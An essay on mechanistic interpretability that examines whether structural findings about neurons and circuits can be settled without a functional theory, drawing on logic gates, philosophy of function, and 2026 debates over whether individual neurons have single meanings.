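# Whether structural findings about neural networks can be settled without a functional theory

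## Structure, function and evidence in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks, the systems behind today's language and image models, produce their outputs. Developers design only the training process, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so interpretability researchers try to recover it by examining the network's internals. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists features, circuits and learned algorithms as what they look for, and notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

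Much of what these researchers report is structural. A structural finding is a claim about which parts a network contains, how they connect and what they respond to. A functional theory describes, at a higher level than the trained parameters, what the network or one of its parts computes and what that computation contributes. Structural evidence often fits two or more incompatible readings equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. It is an open question whether better structural evidence would always eventually favor one reading, or whether some readings would remain equally well supported until someone supplied a functional theory.

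### One gate, two computations

The problem arises even in a simple electronic gate. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two input wires and one output wire, each carrying either a low voltage (0.2–0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0–1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with high = 1 | Reading with low = 1 |
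|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, and OR if low voltage does. An engineer can measure every voltage and still not know which function it computes. The same gate could be used in a factory press or a fire alarm. In the press, a high input means that a hand is on a button, and the press moves only when both hands are on buttons, which is AND. In the alarm, a low input means smoke and a low output rings the bell, so the bell rings when either detector detects smoke, which is OR.

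Some gates avoid this ambiguity because they compute the same function when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. A NOT gate, for example, turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 under either labeling. Logicians call such functions self-dual, and they are rare. Of the 2^(2^n) functions that take n inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1, 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual, which is 4 of the 16 two-input functions and one in 65,536 of the five-input ones. Fresco and colleagues use this count to argue that ambiguity is not limited to tiny devices. But the count covers all possible functions, and the functions that networks learn are hardly a random sample of those.

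In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir distinguishes label swapping from a second source of ambiguity, the choice of which physical states to group together. Suppose a device with low, middle and high voltages outputs high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. It computes OR if middle is grouped with high and AND if middle is grouped with low, with high meaning 1 in both cases. This second ambiguity matters more for neural networks because the quantities inside them vary continuously, so calling a part "on" or "off" requires choosing a threshold.

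Egan, the philosopher whom Shagrir was criticising, disagrees that anything is left unsettled. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan holds that a device's causal organisation fixes how it reacts to its inputs. Any description of what its voltages represent is then a "gloss", which neither explains the behaviour nor determines what the device computes. On this view the press and the alarm differ only in what surrounds the gate. This may be acceptable for gates, but it is harder to accept in interpretability, where researchers routinely make claims about content, such as that a part detects car wheels or stands for the truth of a sentence.

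### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

A neuron in an artificial network is one unit between the input and the output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting number is its activation. Neurons form layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. A neuron with two inputs, two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 gives max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). For inputs of 0 or 1, the result is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this neuron computes the same function as the earlier gate.

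The activations of a layer are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons' activations, and researchers can calculate how far the point lies along it, just as they can read a single neuron's activation.

Researchers often prefer directions because single neurons have proved poor units of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how early work treated the neuron as the natural unit, then ran into polysemantic neurons, which respond to inputs that seem unrelated. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons so that the network can store more features than it has neurons.

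Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the property its content. Here, "feature" means the property, which a network usually represents as a direction. Researchers may agree on exactly which direction matters but disagree on what it represents, so a finding about a vehicle can be secure while its content remains open. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher says produces one behaviour.

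### What counts as evidence about a part

The easiest evidence to gather is about what activates a part of the network. Researchers run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate the part most, and look for what they have in common. The weakness of this method is that different properties can occur together in the data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A neuron that fires for a hundred such photographs might respond to fish, to fingers, or to both together.

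Altering part of a network gives evidence about what that part does downstream. In an ablation, researchers remove a part or fix its activation and see what changes in the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input but replace a part's activation with the value it had on another input. These experiments can distinguish information the network uses from information that is merely present. Several teams trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true, and one team described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly and that a state counts as a belief only if it drives appropriate behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to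 see whether the outputs followed.

If ablating part of a neural network has no effect, the part may do nothing, or another part may have taken over, since networks can contain redundant parts. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, observes that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although in normal circumstances his body does not need it because the right kidney can do the job. A surgeon who removed the left kidney and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that it had done nothing.

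The weights are a third kind of evidence. They show how each neuron transforms the values it receives, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues say that the field concentrates on activations and pays little attention to how the weights compute them. Part of the reason is surely that there are so many weights. A single weight between two polysemantic neurons is also hard to interpret without knowing what either neuron represents.

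### Four senses of "function"

People who disagree about the function of a neuron are sometimes using the word differently.

In the mathematical sense, a function is a mapping from each input to an output. The voltage table above is one example. A theory that describes only what a network returns, such as the sum of two numbers, and not what happens inside it, is a theory of the network's mapping.

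Cummins used "function" to mean the role a part plays in a larger system. On his definition, a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some ability of the whole system. The part must be able to perform the function, and the analysis must adequately explain the system's ability partly by citing what the part can do. A heart pumps and also makes a thumping sound, but pumping is its function because it helps explain how the circulation carries food, oxygen and waste. On an assembly line that makes several products, a worker's task may matter for one product but not for another, so the worker's function depends on which product's manufacture is being explained.

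An obvious objection is that this makes functions too easy to assign. The circulatory system can also make a noise, and relative to *that* ability the heart's function would be to thump. Cummins answers that an analysis is more interesting when the abilities it appeals to are simpler than the ability it explains and different in type from it, and when more of the explanation depends on how those abilities are organised. Explaining a throbbing noise by a throbbing organ does poorly by those measures, though he admits that the difference is one of degree. Accounts of circuits, and proposals that a network runs a particular algorithm, are nearly always theories of function as role, so they also depend on which ability is chosen.

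Biologists often use "function" in a historical sense. Amundson and Lauder, in *Function Without Purpose*, describe the view, popular among philosophers of evolutionary biology, that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In a network, the counterpart of natural selection is training, which changes weights in ways that reduce error, so a part's selected function is the effect by which it reduced error. This can differ from its role. Cummins imagines a stone that fell on a mosaic when a building collapsed. Local people have used its shadow for centuries to tell the time, but that use does not explain why the stone is there. Likewise, if someone could write a trained network's weights by hand, each part would have the same role as its trained counterpart but not the same history. Theories of how structure forms during training use function in this selected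 sense. They are scarcer than descriptions of finished networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says that interpretability has generally given priority to what mechanisms networks have learned, and that there is room for work on why those mechanisms form.

Finally, a theorist can work out the best solution to a task and expect to find it in the network, but the network may have found a different one. Image networks, for example, rely on texture more than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. A theorist who assumed that the network used shape would have searched for the wrong parts. A defender of the approach could reply that hide may well be the better cue in the training photographs, in which case the theorist's mistake was to misdescribe the task.

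### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr sorted questions about information-processing systems into three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The register adds because the shop needs totals. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, add the last column first and carry, or it might work in binary. The implementation level concerns the hardware, which could be gears or silicon.

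The levels do not correspond one to one with the senses of function. Computational theories treat function as a mapping and, where they explain why the mapping suits the task, also as a best solution. Algorithmic theories treat it as a role, and no level covers the history of training.

Findings at one level narrow the options at another without determining which is right. Knowing that a cash register adds, for example, rules out many algorithms but leaves both decimal and binary addition. He et al. complain that interpretability has worked mostly on implementation and a little on algorithms, leaving the computational level, which they think may be primary, relatively unexplored. They cite the worm *C. elegans*, whose full map of neurons and connections did not by itself explain its behavior. The example is weaker than it looks, because a wiring map omits much of what the weights of an artificial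 network provide, such as how strongly one cell drives another.

Accounts at different levels can both be true, such as "it adds" and "it carries the one." Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts. They consider a breakdown good if it helps with prediction, explanation or control, and think different purposes may call for different breakdowns. That seems right about coarse and fine descriptions, but it doesn't resolve direct conflicts. If a register worked out 8 + 5 digit by digit, it did not look the answer up in a stored table on that occasion.

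### Why complete access does not close the question

More data removes underdetermination only in some cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. One orange and eight apples fit the total, and so do two oranges and six apples. Checking the total again would not show which combination the shopper bought, but looking in the bag would. In the encyclopedia's terms, a choice is transiently underdetermined when the evidence so far leaves it open but further evidence could settle it, and permanently underdetermined when no possible evidence could. For networks, it is more useful to ask whether more evidence *of the same kind* would settle the choice. It probably would for the fish neuron, since researchers can show the network fish without hands and hands without fish. It would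 not for the gate, because every further voltage reading confirms the same table.

A cell in the locust shows both situations at once. It fires as an object looms, and its peak rate, which usually triggers the escape, marks the moment when the object fills a certain angle of the insect's view. Gabbiani and colleagues asked whether the cell adds the object's angular size and speed or multiplies them. Addition did not fit the recorded firing rates. Further experiments suggested that the cell's branches compress their signals, at least one of them logarithmically. The signals then seem to add where the branches merge, and the zone that fires the cell seems to roughly exponentiate the total. Since exp(log a + log b) = ab, the cell as a whole multiplies. But as Fresco and colleagues stress, the merging point taken alone can still be described either as adding its inputs or as multiplying the numbers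 whose logarithms it receives, and only the machinery on either side favours multiplication. They concede that a critic may relabel that machinery too, in which case the answer may hold only relative to the surroundings.

Researchers have more access to artificial networks than to brains, and more control over them. With all the weights, a researcher can calculate every activation on any chosen input and repeat the run with any part altered. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so much remains unknown, though more computing reduces it. Even if this work were complete, measurements inside the network could not show whether the gate-like neuron signals "both are present" or "at least one is absent". Let *a* be that neuron's activation, and suppose a later neuron with weight *w* and bias *b* receives *wa + b*. Someone who reads the signal in reverse, as 1 − *a*, can write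 the same quantity as −*w*(1 − *a*) + (*w + b*). The two expressions agree on every input and under intervention, since setting *a* to 0 is the same as setting the reversed signal to 1.

A network's final weights also don't show how training produced them or which of the network's abilities an analyst should explain. Philosophers have worried that, with enough freedom in labelling, any system would compute anything. Fresco and colleagues reply that the physical description to which the labels are applied is a scientific hypothesis, so nobody can choose it at will. The formal version of the question is whether an explanation is identifiable, meaning that it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

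Some of this leftover ambiguity may not be worth resolving. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. By that standard, two readings that always give the same predictions are equally good, and one could report that the gate computes "AND or OR". Fresco and colleagues think this stops too early. They cite the locust case, where a team content with "adds or multiplies" would have had no reason to look for the logarithms.

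## One neuron, several readings: what counts as one concept

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that neuron 55 in its layer 4e (written 4e:55) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called the neuron polysemantic and rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars. When they generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, they saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, but no feature common to all of them.

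Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026 that he revised on 30 October, he argues that 4e:55 detects V shapes. (Figures from the essay given below come from its first version.) On this reading, cat faces and car fronts activate the neuron because both have a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables and reports no response to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

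These extra cases matter more than the neatness of the new label. The description "cat face or car front" also covers the two known things, but it gives no reason to expect a response to flames or pool tables. So the choice between a list and a shape looks like transient underdetermination. More pictures could settle it, and the ones tried so far favour the shape.

They are less clear about which property of the shape matters. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying pointy objects. Cammarata counts it among more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that he thinks detect a pose, whatever the object. Read plainly, these labels should give different predictions for some pictures. A dobermann facing the camera has much the same pose as a fox facing the camera but a different outline. A good test set would include many such pairs, and the label that did better on them would also have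 to cover the cat legs.

### Superposition

If 4e:55 really does mix cats with cars, we need to explain why training would produce such a neuron. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which features share neurons. Sharing can work because most features are absent from any given input. Few photographs show a car, and very few show both a car and a cat, so the two features would rarely interfere with each other.

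Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made this precise with very small networks. In the simplest case, a network must pass two features, x₁ and x₂, through a single hidden unit and reconstruct both from it. Each feature is independently present with probability p. Its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when present and is 0 otherwise. Suppose the hidden unit computes h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reconstructs the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected squared error, summed over both outputs, is p²/3.

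The alternative is to use the unit for x₁ alone and always guess the average for x₂, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7. For features present one time in a hundred, sharing reduces the error about a hundredfold.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two hidden units, and found that the number of features it stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rarer, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features than units, because a space with thousands of dimensions has vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

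In the toy case, all that matters about x₁ and x₂ is that they rarely coincide, so many other pairings would have worked nearly as well. If real networks are like that, a researcher who knows that a neuron responds to cats can infer almost nothing about what else it responds to. The researcher would have to separate the features before studying them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as combinations of entries from a learned dictionary.

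But the toy models show only that superposition can help a network. In the basic experiments, Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, made them unrelated, and trained the network only to store them. A neuron can also be polysemantic for other reasons, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out. In a network with two neurons and two features, for example, one feature might raise both neurons' activations equally, while the other raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

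### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's rival explanation is that a neuron starts with one pattern and grows offshoots. He and several colleagues first suggested this in 2021, in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, and he says he has since watched it happen during training. In his main example, a language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is small and sensible, presumably because "diy" and "do it yourself" appear in similar text and have similar continuations. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find nothing obvious in common between "iy" and "do it yourself".

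Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to very different things, but they differ over why one neuron responds to them all, so they lead to different predictions. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should represent more unrelated features with each one. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had coarser neurons instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

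Cammarata also reports that changing the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. He made the changes to help the deep layers learn, and he attributes the original network's illegible neurons to a design that let its later layers "overflow". But a better architecture might have made superposition unnecessary, in which case we could infer little about the original network from the new one. Cammarata partly addresses this by also retraining the original architecture and following the least legible neurons he could find, which seemed to him to be spreading into neighbouring concepts. The size experiment is stronger evidence, though it too depends on his judgement of what is legible.

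His most direct argument against superposition concerns a different part of InceptionV1. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a neuron for cars feeds into neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and interpreted it as superposition, with the network storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

If the network stores cars as a pattern across its dog neurons, some later neuron should have weights that pick out that pattern. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of ten dog neurons, while a dog adds 2 to just one of them. A later neuron that averages all ten receives 1 for the car and 0.2 for the dog, and a bias of −0.3 then removes the dog's signal. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination, and that the circuit is ordinary generalisation and composition. He adds that, to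 his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right form.

This is a good argument about that circuit. All of InceptionV1's weights are available, so anyone who doubts it can look for a later neuron that recovers the pattern. But several later neurons might recover it jointly, which would be easier to miss, and even if the best-known example of superposition is wrong, superposition could still occur elsewhere. The argument also assumes a view of function in which information about cars that a probe could find in the dog neurons counts only if a later part of the network uses it.

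One weakness of recursive generalisation is that a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost anything. For example, "do it yourself" could lead to furniture, and furniture to Sweden. If every mixture counts as a chain with some links missing, no neuron could count against the theory. Training histories help because they can show whether a neuron went through the intermediate steps. Another check would be to build fake neurons by pooling texts that activate several different real ones, then count how often the same researchers and AI tools find a single meaning in the fake ones.

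### The audits

Cammarata's essay attracted attention mainly for its numbers, which look like an enormous improvement on earlier ones.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) reported low initial scores for descriptions of single neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. They gave GPT-4 the texts that most activated a neuron and had it write a short description of the neuron. They then had GPT-4 use only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other passages, and scored how closely the predictions matched the real values. By their most generous measure, 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for roughly half of the variation in activation.

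| Model | Year | Sample | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a written description predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | neuron poles, preliminary audit | one main job, often with small related offshoots | roughly 90% |

Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

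GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from the tools and the question. Sampling error, only about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons, is too small to explain it. Better AI tools surely account for some of the rise, but the question also changed. In 2023 a neuron passed if a description predicted its activations, even if the description mentioned two unrelated things. A neuron described as "cat faces or car fronts" might have passed that test but would fail a test for one main meaning. Conversely, a neuron with a single clear meaning failed in 2023 if GPT-4 described it badly, or if it responded weakly to many things that the description left out.

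The Qwen3-32B figure also comes from a different model and is calculated per pole rather than per neuron. In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end is a pole. A neuron that responds to tax law at one end and birdsong at the other would count as two poles with one job each, so the share of neurons with a single job could be lower than 90%.

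Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on thresholds. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation an auditor is willing to count. An automated tool also assigned it unrelated jobs, which usually turned out to be cases where the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, but he says that these samples were small. He included an overall score partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he advises against treating it as very precise.

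Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata thinks it matters little where one draws the line, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, and that the important question is why they share a neuron. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but not of the 90% figure, which depends on what counts as one thing.

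### Why similarity does not settle it

A counting argument in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) suggests that an auditor can't measure how similar a neuron's inputs are without first deciding which properties matter. Suppose there are four pictures, showing a cat's face, a car front, a dobermann and a snail's shell. If every possible grouping of the pictures counts as a property, there are 16 properties, and any two pictures share exactly four of them. In general, any two of *n* things share 2^(n−2). The cat is then exactly as similar to the car as it is to the dobermann, until someone decides that certain properties count for more than others. Goodman thought that this decision depends on the purpose. At an airport, an onlooker might compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and a passenger by destination.

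The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin applied the point to human concepts in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). Plums and lawnmowers have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than a thousand kilograms, yet nobody has a concept that covers just the two. When a party guest jumps into the pool fully dressed, people readily classify the guest as drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, even though jumping into pools is hardly a stored feature of drunkenness. Murphy and Medin concluded that people's theories about the world make their concepts coherent and determine which similarities they notice.

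Neurons raise the same problem. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a commentary on Cammarata's essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. Italy produces all of them, but the list seems arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know that. Cammarata found a real case in a large language model. The neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on strings of Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Decoding the strings and translating the Bengali also produced "pr" words.

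Perhaps similarity could be defined by how the network processes inputs. Cammarata suggests something like this when he says that a neuron's meanings sit together because they are similar from the network's point of view. This risks being true by definition, because any two inputs that activate a neuron are alike in at least that respect. By that standard, no neuron could be polysemantic. The claim needs an independent measure of which inputs the network treats alike. One could examine the neuron's function by asking whether the same earlier neurons drive both responses, or whether later neurons use both in the same way.

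### Counting by what activates a neuron

The traditional way to count a neuron's meanings uses only its inputs. It treats the neuron as a detector with as many meanings as there are kinds of thing it detects. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) count this way in *NeuronScope* and describe polysemanticity in large language models as widespread.

The number of concepts a neuron seems to represent also depends on which texts the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in an early language model. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often suggested a single simple concept, while its top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. They attributed this partly to the fact that common datasets each cover only a small part of possible English. A researcher who used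 only one dataset would have reported a clear meaning and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

The 2026 results may have the same problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the commentator testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used and proposed harder ones, including gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Researchers most want interpretability for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and a model's behaviour on ordinary text is a poor sample of that.

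### Counting by the circuits a neuron joins

In Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite Murphy and Medin and accept that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They therefore focus mainly on the neuron's computational role and treat the similarity of its inputs as secondary. The paper, published on 10 November with Cammarata as one of its five authors, is the closest thing to a reply to the complaint about loose definitions.

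For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open-weight language model, they trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. These neurons form a small circuit, called a subcircuit, which can differ between contexts. They group similar subcircuits into "modes" and count the modes. Most neurons have either one mode or one that far outweighs the rest in its effect on the model. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

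One of their examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to "tornado". The inputs alone don't show whether these responses belong together or, if they do, why. Colorado does have tornadoes, but the two words also end in the same three letters. The subcircuits behind the responses can separate these readings. If the same spelling-related neurons drove both responses, that would suggest the shared ending links them. If separate neurons for places and weather drove them, that would suggest the neuron has two roles.

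Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This gives some justification for ignoring weak activations, which had been largely a matter of taste in Cammarata's audit.

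AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions by prediction:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
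- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test. Random text is usually about something else entirely, so "ships" would probably be enough to pick out the *Titanic* neuron's passages. Passages about the *Lusitania* would make a harder test. The 73% figure is more informative because the description must predict how strongly the neuron fires at each point, and the result is measured by its effect on the model. But this figure covers only the strong activations and excludes damage that no replacement could repair.

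Counting modes still requires deciding how similar two subcircuits must be to belong to the same mode. This is the same problem of similarity as before, though with fewer options and better evidence. Whether one mode far outweighs the others also depends on how importance is measured. If the measure is how well the model predicts ordinary text, a mode that matters once in a million documents will count for very little, even though a safety researcher might consider it the most important thing the neuron does.

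### Counting by what a neuron adds

A third group of results concerns neurons' outputs. In a language model, each neuron of this type adds to a running total that passes from layer to layer and finally determines the next word. The neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, so however much its inputs vary, it can only move the total in one direction or the opposite one.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, worked out which words these fixed directions promote. They were in a fellows' programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their best example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It is active for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", though its inputs alone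 make it look as polysemantic as 4e:55 once did. An automated description based on those inputs did not mention the name.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The method is biased towards a low count because each neuron has only one direction to read. But the count could still have been high if superposition had packed features together arbitrarily, since a single direction might then often have promoted both "cat" and "car", which seems to be rare.

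Whether "John" is one concept depends on what we want to explain. It is one word, and a theory of how the model picks its next word doesn't have to divide it further. But the program and the evangelist are different things, so a theory of what information the model has about each would have to separate the two uses. If different neurons drive the two responses, counting by subcircuits could well give two modes where Shone and Dunlap count one contribution. The two counts would not contradict each other, because in Cummins's terms they assign the neuron a role in explaining different abilities. Counting by detectors would give yet another answer.

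Cammarata now seems to prefer this way of thinking. He used to think of neurons as nouns, with one for cars and another for curves. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes his newer view that the better question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out." For 4e:55, this means asking what later neurons do with its signal. If a cat neuron combined it with evidence of fur and a car neuron combined it with evidence of metal, "V shape" would describe its contribution well. If later neurons used it as evidence for cats, and other neurons had to cancel the signal from cars, the 2020 reading would look better, even though V shapes predict when the neuron fires.

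### Whether labelled neurons would be enough

Goodfire has a commercial interest in neural networks being readable. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. In November it announced a training method that uses signals from inside a model to reward it for solving tasks in the right way. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company is betting that internal concepts will become cleaner as models grow, although it had tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest. The method reads concepts with probes, so it does not require each neuron to have a single meaning.

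Researchers have reached related conclusions independently of Goodfire. Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap's results support the same conclusion. But Goodfire's own *the world inside neural networks* argues that networks often do not store concepts as straight directions. In a model of a car on a hill, changing the activations in a straight line from one car position to another produced garbled output along the way. The concept "position" seems to lie along a curve. A neuron that responds to one stretch of that curve might have a clear label, but the label would not reveal the curve.

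Nanda's larger worry, as reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have the whole picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but researchers could not detect the plan from them. Tigges and colleagues can partly answer this worry, since tracing subcircuits can show what neurons do in combination. But they characterise the circuits around one neuron at a time, and there are far too many possible combinations to check them all.

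The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts, and usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, and the model recalled it by several paths.

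## Many circuits for one behaviour

A language model may recall a fact by several paths, so a researcher who traces one of them may not have found the only circuit for the behaviour. Even a single circuit may have several interpretations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often such multiple explanations occur by training networks so small that they could check huge numbers of candidate explanations one by one.

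### When explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into a circuit and a mapping. The circuit is the part of the network where the computation happens. The mapping identifies the computation by matching the circuit's activations to the variables of an algorithm. For example, in an explanation of how a network recognises rectangles, some neurons in the circuit might be mapped to edge detection, others to right-angle detection, and a final one to a check for four right angles.

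An explanation is identifiable only if no incompatible explanation meets the same standard of validity. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of detail, such as those of the cash register, are therefore compatible.

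Findings that locate a behaviour in different parts of a network don't always conflict. If neurons 1 and 2 are enough to produce a behaviour, neurons 3 and 4 might also be enough. These claims conflict only if each pair is meant to be *the* way the network produces the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit" from earlier papers, which suggests that researchers usually mean this.

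Some researchers explain a behaviour by first locating a circuit that reproduces it and then interpreting the circuit's parts as variables in an algorithm. They test the circuit by measuring its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. They can also test whether the interpretation is consistent. It is consistent if running one step of the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same answer as translating first and then running one step of the algorithm.

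Other researchers first choose an algorithm and then look for activations that behave like its variables. They test candidate activations by making the same interchange intervention in the network and the algorithm and comparing the outputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of interventions for which the outputs agree.

### Exhaustive search in small networks

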